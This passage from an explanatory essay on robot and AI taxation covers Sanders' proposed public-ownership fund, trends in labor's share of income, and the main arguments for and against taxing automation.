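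Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models. Their funds grew out of oil income, whereas his would take shares from existing owners, a form of tax Congress has never collected. A one-time tax on existing companies would do little to discourage new investment if investors believed it would not be repeated. If they expected another, they would demand higher returns before investing in new companies.

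The bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But the idea has some support in both parties. Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*.

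### The case for taxing the gains

Supporters of these taxes point out that when a robot replaces a welder, the savings on wages go to the company's owners, its customers and the robot maker. Labor's share of income in private businesses outside farming fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. On a different measure, employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times reported in December that the year was on course to be the first below 50 percent since records began in 1929.

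The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, disputes that labor's share has declined and that the tax system favors capital. Even if the figures above are right, the fall in labor's share has many possible causes besides automation, including weaker unions and imports, so it is a stronger reason to tax capital in general than to tax robots.

Falling wages would also reduce federal revenue. Ramzanali reports that taxes on labor provide about three-quarters of that revenue, so the economy could grow while funding for public services shrank.

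The remaining argument is that people may accept machines more readily if they share in the gains, as West Coast dockworkers did when they gave up their work rules in return for a fund. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told billionaires that if they did not support a good version of such taxes, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob." In a poll for Working Families Power, a progressive group with an interest in the result, 69 percent of working-class voters favored taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI.

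### The case against

The most practical objection to a robot tax is that robots are hard to define. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking, "What counts as one robot?" A fixed arm, a computer-controlled cutting machine and a wheeled sled all replace some human work. If each robot were taxed the same amount, companies would buy fewer, larger ones. A tax on robot purchases changes what companies buy in a way that a tax on profits does not, so *On Robot Revolution and Taxation* (Marwala, 2018) goes too far in concluding that a robot tax amounts to a higher corporate tax. Still, the line between the two would be hard to enforce.

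Taxing companies that cut their payrolls would avoid the need to define a robot, but Wamhoff and colleagues point out that a new company could open with machines and no workers and owe nothing. It could then undercut an older company that still employed people.

Opponents also worry that production would move abroad. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Roll Call that if the country taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." The risk depends on the industry. A mileage charge would not send trucking work overseas, since a truck between Dallas and Houston has to run in Texas, but a car maker could build its next plant in another country. Losing a plant to foreign competitors usually hurts workers and towns more than automating it does, so a high tax on factory robots could harm the people it was meant to protect.

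The last objection is that workers' wages would fall. Most economists think that people earn more when they have better tools, so a tax that reduces investment eventually reduces pay. According to TaxProf Blog, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel replied in December 2025 that advanced robots would undermine this reasoning, presumably because a machine that can do the whole job doesn't need a worker to use it. Today's factories still have machines that workers use as well as machines that replace them, and a tax on all capital falls on both.

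One study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found that workers bore 35 percent of the cost of local corporate taxes. If the same were true of a national tax, workers would gain overall if they got back more than 35 cents of every dollar it cost.
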